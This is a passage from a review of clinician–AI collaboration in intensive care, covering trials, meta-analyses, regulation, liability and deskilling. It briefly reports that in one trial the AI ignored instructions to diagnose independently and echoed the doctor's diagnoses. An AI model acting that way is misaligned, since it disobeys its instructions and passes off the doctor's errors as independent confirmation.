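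Real clinicians also have to guess whether to follow the AI or their own diagnosis. When their errors are unrelated to the AI's, exactly one of the two is right for 38 patients. Following the AI for all 38 gives 80 correct diagnoses in total, and tossing a coin gives 75 on average, so the clinician who ends up with 76 does only slightly better than a coin toss. To do better than the AI, a clinician has to correct it more often than they replace its right answers with wrong ones. The clinician with 76 might have overruled the AI for 24 of the 38 patients, correcting it 10 times and introducing an error 14 times.

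This arithmetic leaves out answers that neither the clinician nor the AI would have reached alone. In the sepsis experiment, for example, many physicians chose a conditional plan for Margaret Kim that was not among the AI's options.

### What the meta-analyses found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest analysis across fields, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The analysis is now mostly of historical interest, because its studies date from January 2020 to June 2023.

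The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

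Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but part of the pattern follows from the definition of complementarity, which requires the team to do better than both the person and the AI alone. People improved with AI whether they or the AI did better alone. If they were already better than the AI, any improvement counted as complementarity, but if they were worse, they first had to make up the whole difference.

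The results also depended on the type of task. Combining people and AI lowered performance when people chose between fixed options, and combinations did significantly better when people created something, such as a text or an image. This is some reason to expect more from shared note-writing than from shared treatment choices. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, so the analysis provides little evidence about the division of labour that ICU staff described to Bienefeld and colleagues.

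Health care shows a similar pattern. Liu, Zhang and colleagues pooled 52 studies in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare: 1 + 1 > 2?* (2025). According to Qian's *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026), the review found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that a clinician with AI did better than either alone less often than expected. Qian doesn't say how often. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, apparently describing the same review, calls it "rare" for the team to beat both.

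Liu and colleagues also found that teams did best when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment, and worse when either the clinician or the AI finished and handed over to the other.

Clinicians can also fail to benefit from an AI that is better than they are. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team, in which the AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy. Seeing its output did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. The output helped when they were unsure and the AI was confident, but made them worse when the AI was uncertain. Rajpurkar therefore proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. Clinicians would then have fewer disagreements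 to settle, but the plan's safety depends on how accurate the AI's confidence is.

### Two trials with the same cases

The best-known early trial of a language model found almost no benefit to doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it.

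Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same cases and scoring with 70 other physicians and got a better result. They set up a version of GPT-4 to assess the case and comment on where its assessment agreed and disagreed with the physician's. Some physicians consulted the AI from the start. Others answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then pasted their answers into the AI and could revise them.

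Physicians averaged 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first themselves. Unaided physicians scored 75%, based on the first answers of those who consulted the AI second. The AI alone scored 87%, though the abstract gives 90%, which seems to be the median. Both groups scored below the AI, though not significantly, but with only 30 AI answers in the comparison, the study could easily have missed a modest gap.

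Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement, but the two trials also differed in other ways. About 32% of Goh's participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of Everett's. Everett's participants also had to paste the whole case into the AI, so they got a full answer even if they weren't good at prompting. That requirement alone might explain much of the improvement.

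The trial slightly favours having the AI go first. Overall scores were three points higher in that order, but the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Physicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, when the AI went first, although this was a secondary outcome. The AI still helped when it went second. After physicians consulted it, their scores on those parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

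Letting the doctor go first also had an unexpected drawback, because the AI apparently did not follow its instructions to make its own diagnoses before considering the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. An AI that repeats the doctor's list also repeats the doctor's errors, which moves the pair towards the bottom row of the table above, and the doctor may take the agreement as independent confirmation.

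Later work suggests that this influence can help or harm. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested models from five developers on published case records and found that a clinician's reasoning sometimes improved the AI's advice and sometimes made it worse. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input improved the models' diagnoses of complex cases. A physician's input should help when their reasoning is on the right track, but it may not be when they need a second opinion.

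Newer models have raised clinicians' scores, but not to the level of the models alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians named the right kidney diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases unaided and 57.5% with AI, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The AI seldom led clinicians to change a right answer to a wrong one, so their main problem was failing to take its good advice often enough. The meta-analysis *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

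### Language models and critically ill patients

Critical care has only a few such studies. *A large language model improves clinicians’ diagnostic performance* (Wu, Huang and He, 2025) reported that clinicians diagnosed complex critical illness better with a model's help. *Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians, AI and the two together, using the records of 200 patients admitted to an emergency ICU in Guangzhou in 2023. Three junior doctors with two to three years' experience diagnosed the patients from their admission data, with and without DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China. Three senior doctors set the reference diagnoses.

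Working alone, the juniors correctly diagnosed 136 patients. With DeepSeek's help they correctly diagnosed 158, but DeepSeek alone got 172 right. The juniors would therefore have made 14 more correct diagnoses by copying its answer every time than they did by using it as an aid. Huang and colleagues still conclude that human supervision should remain mandatory at every step. Their accuracy figures don't support that conclusion, though there may be other good reasons for it.

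Juniors using DeepSeek were supposed to make their own diagnosis before reviewing the AI's, yet their reported average was 7.0 minutes per patient, compared with 11.3 for juniors working alone. Either the timing left out part of the work, or the juniors put less effort into their first diagnosis when they knew help was coming. Less effort would mean losing some of the independent judgement that makes pairing a clinician with AI useful.

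The table compares the trials and studies that measured clinicians alone, AI alone, and clinicians with AI. The last column shows how far the clinicians' score moved toward the AI's score when they used it, as a share of the gap between the two scores.

| Study | Clinicians alone | With AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, general cases (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
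| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Nephrology trial | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| Huang and colleagues, emergency ICU | 68% | 79% | 86% | 61% |

A model's score in one hospital does not reliably predict its score in another. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 184 patients from an emergency ICU in Shenzhen. With data from the whole hospital stay, Qiyuan, a model built for critical care, named the main diagnosis correctly for 64.1% of patients. GPT-5.1 scored 59.2% and a newer DeepSeek model 57.1%, and the differences among these three could be due to chance. An older DeepSeek model had scored 86% in Guangzhou with admission data alone. The two hospitals had different patients and different judges, so neither figure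 shows how accurate DeepSeek is in intensive care generally. Zheng and colleagues did not test doctors. To learn whether its doctors should defer to a model, a unit would have to test both on its own patients.

Some studies cannot show that an AI is better than doctors, because they treat the doctors' decisions as the right answers and count any disagreement against the AI. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) used this measure and found that ChatGPT agreed with doctors about discharge for 87% of 398 patients, and for 78% in borderline cases. Some of the cases were also easy, because the researchers used data from the day before death for patients who died in the ICU.

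### From test cases to patients

Better answers on test cases do not necessarily mean healthier patients. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that nearly half of clinical AI studies still use simulated scenarios. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that most of its 140 studies reported benefits, usually in short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model in real consultations at 16 Kenyan clinics. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors there. The AI read the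 officers' notes as they wrote them and alerted them to possible mistakes.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the AI and 2.0% of patients whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Expert reviewers rated the AI group's notes as better, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Some of that improvement may reflect better writing more than better care, because the officers revised their notes in response to the AI's comments.

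Two things probably reduced the effect on patients. About 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, so there were few failures for better decisions to prevent. The officers also often didn't follow the advice fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts considered their response justified only 28% of the time.

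An ICU would differ on the first point because its patients die far more often, so a better or worse decision could change the number of deaths more. The second problem could easily occur there too, since intensive care doctors also tend to follow only part of a recommendation.

### What is left for the clinician to add?

In Microsoft's study in *Science* in October 2026, its AI system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases. Physicians scored 36% with reference materials and 22% without, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report. On cases from American emergency departments, the AI scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

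The test is more realistic than a written case that gives all the facts at the start. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, explains that the physician or AI has to decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and releases only the information requested.

In MAI-DxO, one model plays five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who watches the cost. The Chinese commentary *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (字母榜, 2026) describes a patient with weak legs, repeated falls and bleeding gums. GPT-5 alone pursued nerve disorders. The five-doctor version linked the bleeding gums to the patient's stomach bypass and lack of fruit, tested for vitamin C and found scurvy.

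These scores are for physicians and AI working separately, but they suggest how hard it would be for a physician to improve on the AI. If their errors were unrelated, then in 100 of the difficult cases only the AI would be right in about 53 and only the physician in about 6. To improve on the AI, a physician would have to overrule it correctly in some of those 6 cases and wrongly in fewer of the 53. Almost any physician would do better by always deferring to the AI.

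That argument holds only where the AI is stronger than the clinician. The physicians in the study were generalists, and 박 cites TechCrunch's objection that specialists or a team would normally handle such cases. An ICU team on its round is closer to that than to a generalist working alone. The AI's advantage in diagnosis also may not extend to treatment. In the October 2026 sepsis experiment, physicians given a single recommendation made more optimal choices than the model or unaided physicians, though the difference from unaided physicians was not significant. Physicians who defer to the AI also adopt its mistakes, as the automation bias trial of AI-trained physicians showed.

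Clinicians may defer to AI more over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists using AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. Mortality did not change. When radiologists diagnosed a clot the AI had not flagged, neither the radiologist nor the AI detected a clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of those diagnoses may have been false alarms, but treatment could also have dissolved some of the clots.

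The better argument for the clinician is that being with the patient may provide information the AI doesn't have. Nearly all these experiments removed any such advantage by giving the clinician and the AI the same written facts. Even in Microsoft's test, where the AI could ask questions, it could find out about bleeding gums only because a person had once looked at them and written down what they saw.

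An ICU doctor can find out things that are not in the record, such as whether raising a patient's legs increases their blood pressure. New information like this is a much better reason to overrule the AI than a different reading of the recorded data, which the AI may well interpret better than the doctor.

The doctor could also enter the result and ask the AI again. The doctor would then contribute mainly as an observer, and the AI might still be better at judging what the observation means. The patient's response to the leg raise gives the AI new evidence, but if the doctor enters a suspected diagnosis, the AI may just agree with it. Someone also has to think of raising her legs and notice when a reading on the monitor cannot be right.

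Trials with real patients could show how much working with AI helps clinicians. Microsoft has arranged one with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Power's *AI Assistance for Critical Illness* describes a randomised trial in medical ICUs, starting with two community hospitals, that compares usual care with usual care plus advice from a language model. The trial should show whether the advice helps ICU doctors. To learn whether doctors with the advice also do better than the AI alone, the researchers would have to score the model's own diagnoses against the final ones.

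## Who is responsible for a shared decision, and can staff keep the skill to check it?

Doctors who follow AI advice can expect to answer for the result, even if they had no practical way to check it. American and European rules deal mainly with the software and leave largely unsettled who pays when a patient is harmed. It is also uncertain whether doctors lose skill by working with AI. One colonoscopy study found that doctors performed worse without AI than they had before they started using it, but later studies did not find this. There is no comparable evidence from intensive care.

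### Does accountability require control?

According to one argument, people can fairly be held accountable only for what they control. A clinician would then be accountable for an AI output only if they could understand it, predict how the system would behave and overrule it. The flowchart by Bienefeld and colleagues follows the same logic by moving accountability away from users who cannot interpret the output.

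*Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Van Voorst, 2024) reports similar views from discussions with 121 doctors and nurses and 35 ethicists and software engineers. One professor asked whether weather forecasters understand their algorithms or take the blame when the algorithms are wrong, and why doctors should be treated differently. Van Voorst thinks it naive to expect clinicians to supervise AI, because they are trained in medicine, they have little time to keep up with new software, and hospitals expect AI to make them faster. Responsibility could therefore shift from the people who design and buy the software to those who use it.

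The usual reply is that doctors are already responsible for how they use tools they cannot inspect. Few could explain exactly how a laboratory analyser measures potassium, but they still have to use the result competently.

A hypothetical case tests both positions. At three in the morning, a resident is the only doctor on the unit and is treating a patient on two vasopressors, noradrenaline and vasopressin. The software correctly reports that the patient's blood pressure is low and recommends doubling the noradrenaline. But a recent update has stopped it from counting the vasopressin, so the recommended dose is too high. The resident follows the recommendation, and the patient develops a dangerous heart rhythm.

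The resident could have overruled the software but, after months of sound advice, had no reason to expect it to fail. The explanation on the screen was true but left out the fault. Under the control argument, blaming the resident for the fault itself would be unfair. The resident did control other things, such as whether to raise the dose in small steps, watch the monitor or phone a senior doctor.

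The comparison with laboratory tests leads to much the same conclusion. If a doctor treats a falsely high potassium result, the laboratory is responsible for the wrong number, and the doctor is responsible for missing any signs that it did not fit the patient. This shows that doctors can be accountable without understanding how a tool works, but not that they should answer for its hidden faults.

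AI advice is also harder to check than a laboratory result. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that laboratory instruments supply data for the doctor to interpret, while AI supplies an interpretation. A doctor who doubts a potassium result can send another blood sample, but if AI software recommends the wrong dose, running it again on the same record would probably give the same answer.

It would be fair to hold doctors responsible for a shared decision even if they don't fully understand the software, but the right to refuse its advice isn't enough. They should also know how often it is wrong and for which patients, see which data it used, and have time to refuse. If the screen had listed the drugs the software counted, the resident could have noticed that vasopressin was missing and would bear more of the blame. The developer should be responsible for the update, and the hospital for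 installing it without adequate checks.

*Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* proposes a similar division of responsibility for chatbots that patients consult. Clinicians would not answer for internal failures of models they did not develop, deploy, control or audit.

Many clinicians accept responsibility for decisions made with AI. In British interviews reported in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, most participants thought clinicians should ultimately be responsible for patient outcomes, though one doctor asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* asked junior doctors who would be responsible for an adverse event involving AI. In their answers, 38% named the clinician alone, another 48% included the clinician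 among those responsible, and nobody named the developer alone. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 29 people, and neither study was specific to intensive care.

### What American regulators expect a doctor to check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical decision support as a medical device and leaves the rest alone. Its current position is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued in January. Software for health professionals escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these conditions:

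- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as continuous readings from a monitor.
- It works from medical information, such as a single blood test result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports the professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

For the last condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and on what data. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. A warning that the software had no record of vasopressin might have stopped the resident.

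Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the last condition, however good its explanations are, because the FDA thinks that the user is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review them. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias. The guidance includes several examples close to intensive care:

| Software | Status |
|---|---|
| Standard sets of orders for admission to critical care | Not a device, if staff can review the basis |
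| Several options for intravenous fluid, based on a hospital patient's daily blood tests | Not a device, if staff can review the basis |
| Alert for sepsis, based on information in the patient's record | Device |
| Alert for deterioration, based on hourly oxygen and heart rate readings | Device |

Software that advised a specific noradrenaline dose for an unstable patient would almost certainly be a medical device too, which would bring it under FDA oversight but not ban it. The FDA in effect accepts part of the control argument, namely that when a doctor has no time to check the advice, somebody else has to check the software beforehand.

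It is still unclear which software counts as time-critical. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA did not define the term when it moved its limit on such software from the third condition to the fourth, and it kept the same overall approach. Choosing fluids for Heather Thompson might take five minutes or an hour, depending on how fast her blood pressure is falling, so the same software could support an urgent decision for one patient and a routine one for another.

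The guidance also favours a list of options over a specific directive. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A list may preserve the doctor's freedom to choose, but in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians did no better with lists than with a single recommendation.

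### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closer to writing the control argument into law. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

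These duties will cover most AI decision support in intensive care. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI medical devices count as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess them, as it does for the vast majority. But the duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, because an amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed them by a year. Until then, manufacturers still have to comply with existing device law.

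The duties could also narrow before they take effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the European Commission limit AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing describes a separate Commission proposal that would apply the Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

The amendment has softened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff using AI understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. A hospital could more easily satisfy the new wording with an online course. A cardiology professor told van Voorst that colleagues attend such training just to meet the requirement, while thinking about their next patient.

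Even the full oversight duty would give the resident limited help, because only the hospital can make sure that somebody has time to use the clear display and stop button a developer can provide.

### Who pays when the advice was wrong?

American malpractice law generally asks whether a doctor gave the care that a reasonable doctor would have given. That test still applies when a doctor uses AI, and the doctor cannot assume that following the AI's advice will be a defence. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) drew largely on cases about other software because courts had decided few cases about injuries involving medical AI.

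Experiments with members of the public give some idea of how juries might react. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected AI advice and the patient came to harm. When the AI had advised standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had advised unusual care, they did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting it.

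*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) found that people were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. An ICU doctor who rejects an alert may face the same problem, because the hospital's records will show that the software gave a warning. Fear of being sued could therefore lead doctors to rely too much on AI. However, the study's participants judged short written cases, while real jurors would hear expert witnesses and lawyers on both sides.

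In Europe, patients may find it easier to claim against the developer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Injured patients will be able to seek compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but they will generally still have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury. This would help more in the case of the faulty update than in a dispute over fluid or vasopressors, where it may be impossible to prove that the advice was wrong.

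### What critical care specialists recommend

*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (2025), a consensus statement by 22 experts, says clinicians should be in charge of introducing AI but should not bear all the responsibility. The experts want hospitals to set up AI committees, and they want patients to help define what AI may do and who is accountable for it. They also call for laws that settle who is liable when AI contributes to harm and ensure that insurance covers that liability.

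They recommend teaching data science and the limits of AI from medical school onwards. Doctors should learn to judge whether an output is plausible, consistent with biology and in line with their clinical reasoning, rather than expect a complete explanation.

This advice is sensible, but it might not have helped the resident, because a higher dose of noradrenaline was a plausible response to low blood pressure. In the Pakistani trial, errors in AI advice still misled AI-trained physicians. A committee that tested each update before it reached patients would have had a better chance of finding the fault.

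### Did colonoscopists lose skill?

Staff can check AI advice only if they keep the skill to do the task themselves. The best-known evidence that they may lose it comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors before and after the centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it in both periods.

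Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced. In about the first three months afterwards, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies done without AI. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

But this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have seen different patients or worked faster, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

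Detection also fell unevenly, by 8.4 and 12.1 points in the two centres that started with the highest rates but by only about 1 and 4 points in the other two. Some of this could be regression to the mean, where more ordinary results tend to follow unusually high ones.

In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already fallen. That is possible, but the rate could also have been lower because the later patients had fewer adenomas.

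Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have lost their skill in three months. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have become used to AI's help and paid less attention on days without it. If so, their performance might recover much sooner than if they had lost skill.

### The replies and later studies

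Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), a Dutch group that includes intensive care staff, replied in the same journal that doctors may be reallocating their skills. A doctor who relies on AI to spot polyps can spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They think this is unsafe unless hospitals preserve the skills staff need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure whether doctors improved at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

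A larger Norwegian study has since found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
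|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did significantly better with AI, but after it was removed, their adjusted performance was no better or worse than before they used it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the study does not rule out an effect nearly as large as the one in the Polish study.

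Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and that any harm may disappear after the AI is removed. A Japanese study does not fit this explanation well. Its researchers report in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that doctors maintained their performance while alternating between colonoscopies with and without AI. But the study ran for three years, so the doctors could have improved for other reasons, and the researchers urge caution.

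There is no comparable evidence for intensive care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which searched four databases in the summer of 2026, relies only on the Polish study for evidence that doctors lose unaided skill. Colonoscopists repeat one visual task many times a week, whereas an intensivist may seldom face a particular emergency and could lose the ability to manage it sooner than a colonoscopist loses theirs, but this is a guess.

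Trainees may never learn the skill in the first place. Van Voorst gives the example of nurses who switched from home visits to video calls. They knew from earlier visits that a pile of dirty dishes could mean a patient was not coping, so they worried about what the camera missed and found other ways to check. A nurse who had only ever worked by video might not know what to look for.

### Practising without AI

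Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule "AI-off practice", either in routine work or in simulation, and separately measure staff performance with and without AI. In another reply in the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend sessions without AI for trainees and structured tests of competence. Neither letter reports a trial of these measures.

In intensive care, switching off a useful warning system so that staff can practise without it could harm a patient. Simulation avoids that risk and lets staff rehearse rare failures, such as software that omits a drug. Doctors could also practise during real care by stating their own plan before seeing the AI's advice, at least when the decision is not urgent.

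Measuring doctors' unaided skill would take a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period. An ICU would rarely have that many comparable decisions from one doctor, and experts might disagree about which were right. The unit could pool its doctors' results to look for an overall decline, but it would need standard simulated cases to find out whether a particular doctor could still manage without AI.

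## How should these systems be designed and tested?

AI for intensive care should focus on decisions that protocols leave open, show which data it used, and never delay treatment that a patient obviously needs. The evidence supports these aims better than it supports any particular screen design, because most of it comes from small studies and written cases. Hospitals should therefore test a new design in stages, beginning where mistakes cannot affect a patient.

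### What each piece of information does to a doctor's reasoning

An AI display usually contains several pieces of information, so an experiment on the whole display cannot show which piece influenced the doctor. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues treated each piece as a separate "cue" and examined how it affected physicians' thinking. After joining the six ICU teams on their rounds, they asked 25 critical care fellows to think aloud over Zoom while deciding how to treat four complex sepsis patients. Each fellow saw a different AI display for each of three patients and no AI for the remaining one.

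The researchers built eight kinds of cue from the features, treatments and outcomes of the 100 most similar past patients.

| Cue | Main effects on the fellows |
|---|---|
| Features the patient shares with similar patients | None observed |
| Unusual features of the patient | Made them sort out conflicting signs |
| Risk score | A high or low score confirmed a plan, and a middling one led them to gather more information |
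| Difference in risk between treatments | Helped them choose, or reassured them that either choice was acceptable |
| How often other doctors chose a treatment | Reassured them if it was common and gave them second thoughts if it was rare |
| Whether other doctors agreed on one treatment | Agreement swayed them, and disagreement left them free to choose |
| Mention of a treatment | Made them consider it |
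| Recommended treatment | They accepted it, adapted it or worked out why it was wrong |

Mentioning a treatment had a surprisingly large effect. Richard Sullivan, a man in his seventies, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid in his body. All the AI displays for him mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them, while only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. A list of options can therefore influence treatment even if it recommends none of them.

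The cue about unusual features helped some fellows commit to a bolder plan. It showed that Deborah Walker had a history of heart valve disease, although her latest scan showed none. Four of the five fellows who saw this looked into the conflict and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six fellows without AI gave her more than a litre, but the doctors who had actually treated her did. The model would have recommended giving less.

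An accurate cue can also lead doctors to a questionable decision. Esther Goldberg, a patient in her eighties, risked needing a ventilator if she received more fluid. Many fellows were choosing between fluid and a vasopressor. Everyone who saw that most doctors had given similar patients no vasopressor chose fluid, though the cue was only about vasopressors. Her own doctors had given neither and used diuretics instead.

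Only five or six fellows saw each display for a given patient, and the researchers did not measure whether the cues improved decisions. Their results are most useful for choosing what to test in a larger experiment.

### When physicians wanted help

Physicians saw little use for AI in the first hours of sepsis, when they already have guidelines for giving antibiotics and fluid quickly. At most, they wanted it to confirm they were following them. They were more interested in help with later decisions, such as how much more fluid to give or whether to withdraw several treatments at once as a patient recovered. One physician described a specialised unit as having no evidence to work from.

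They also wanted help that fitted their goals. One fellow thought the risk of death was the right outcome to predict, while another was thinking about how to get patients off vasopressors. Several wanted to form their own impression first and look at unusual features later, for example if the patient failed to improve.

Physicians were open to help only when they thought a case was complex, and many considered some of the study's cases straightforward even though the researchers had chosen them for their complexity. A tool that helps only when asked will therefore not reach doctors who are wrongly confident. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing what other doctors did, which sometimes led fellows to drop an unusual plan but could also discourage a doctor who has good reason to depart from usual practice. Records of past decisions also cannot reflect what doctors have since learned from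 trials such as ARISE FLUIDS.

In complex cases, fellows most wanted what one called "true data", such as the outcomes of similar patients who had received different treatments. These figures resemble trial results but can be badly misleading, because doctors withdraw treatment from patients who are already recovering. In the Thompson and Walker cases, the figures favoured giving neither fluid nor vasopressors, which many fellows rejected as implausible. They would find a subtler bias much harder to spot. Designers who include such figures should label them as a record of what happened to other patients, not a prediction of what the treatment would do for the current patient.

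### Six ways to offer help

A single recommendation is quick to read, but it can also be easy to follow when it is wrong. In the later sepsis experiment, physicians did better with a single recommendation than with a list of treatments to avoid, although no form of advice was significantly better than none. Several options leave more room for judgement but take longer to compare, and one fellow asked why the display should include treatments that no reasonable doctor would choose. Offering several options makes most sense when two or three treatments are closely matched and the software can show what would decide between them.

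Organising information without giving advice avoids the risk of a wrong recommendation, but it did not improve accuracy by itself in the trauma experiment. It may help more if it shows people what they have yet to check, as Cassandra did in Wolf and colleagues' Würzburg simulation. Each symptom appeared as a green box if present, grey if absent and blue if a person had to check it. One tick meant the system had assessed the symptom, and two meant the team had confirmed it. The team could confirm some symptoms only with a blood gas test, which is probably why every team with the display ordered one.

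Another approach is for the system to help with the steps that come before a decision. According to Wolf and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024), the developers of the SepsisLab system, argue that most decision support competes with the doctor over the final answer, when it could help to form hypotheses, gather data and weigh the possibilities. For example, it could show how uncertain a prediction is and which further test would reduce the uncertainty. This fits ICU practice well. A fellow who saw a middling risk score for Thompson planned to give a little fluid quickly and see how she responded.

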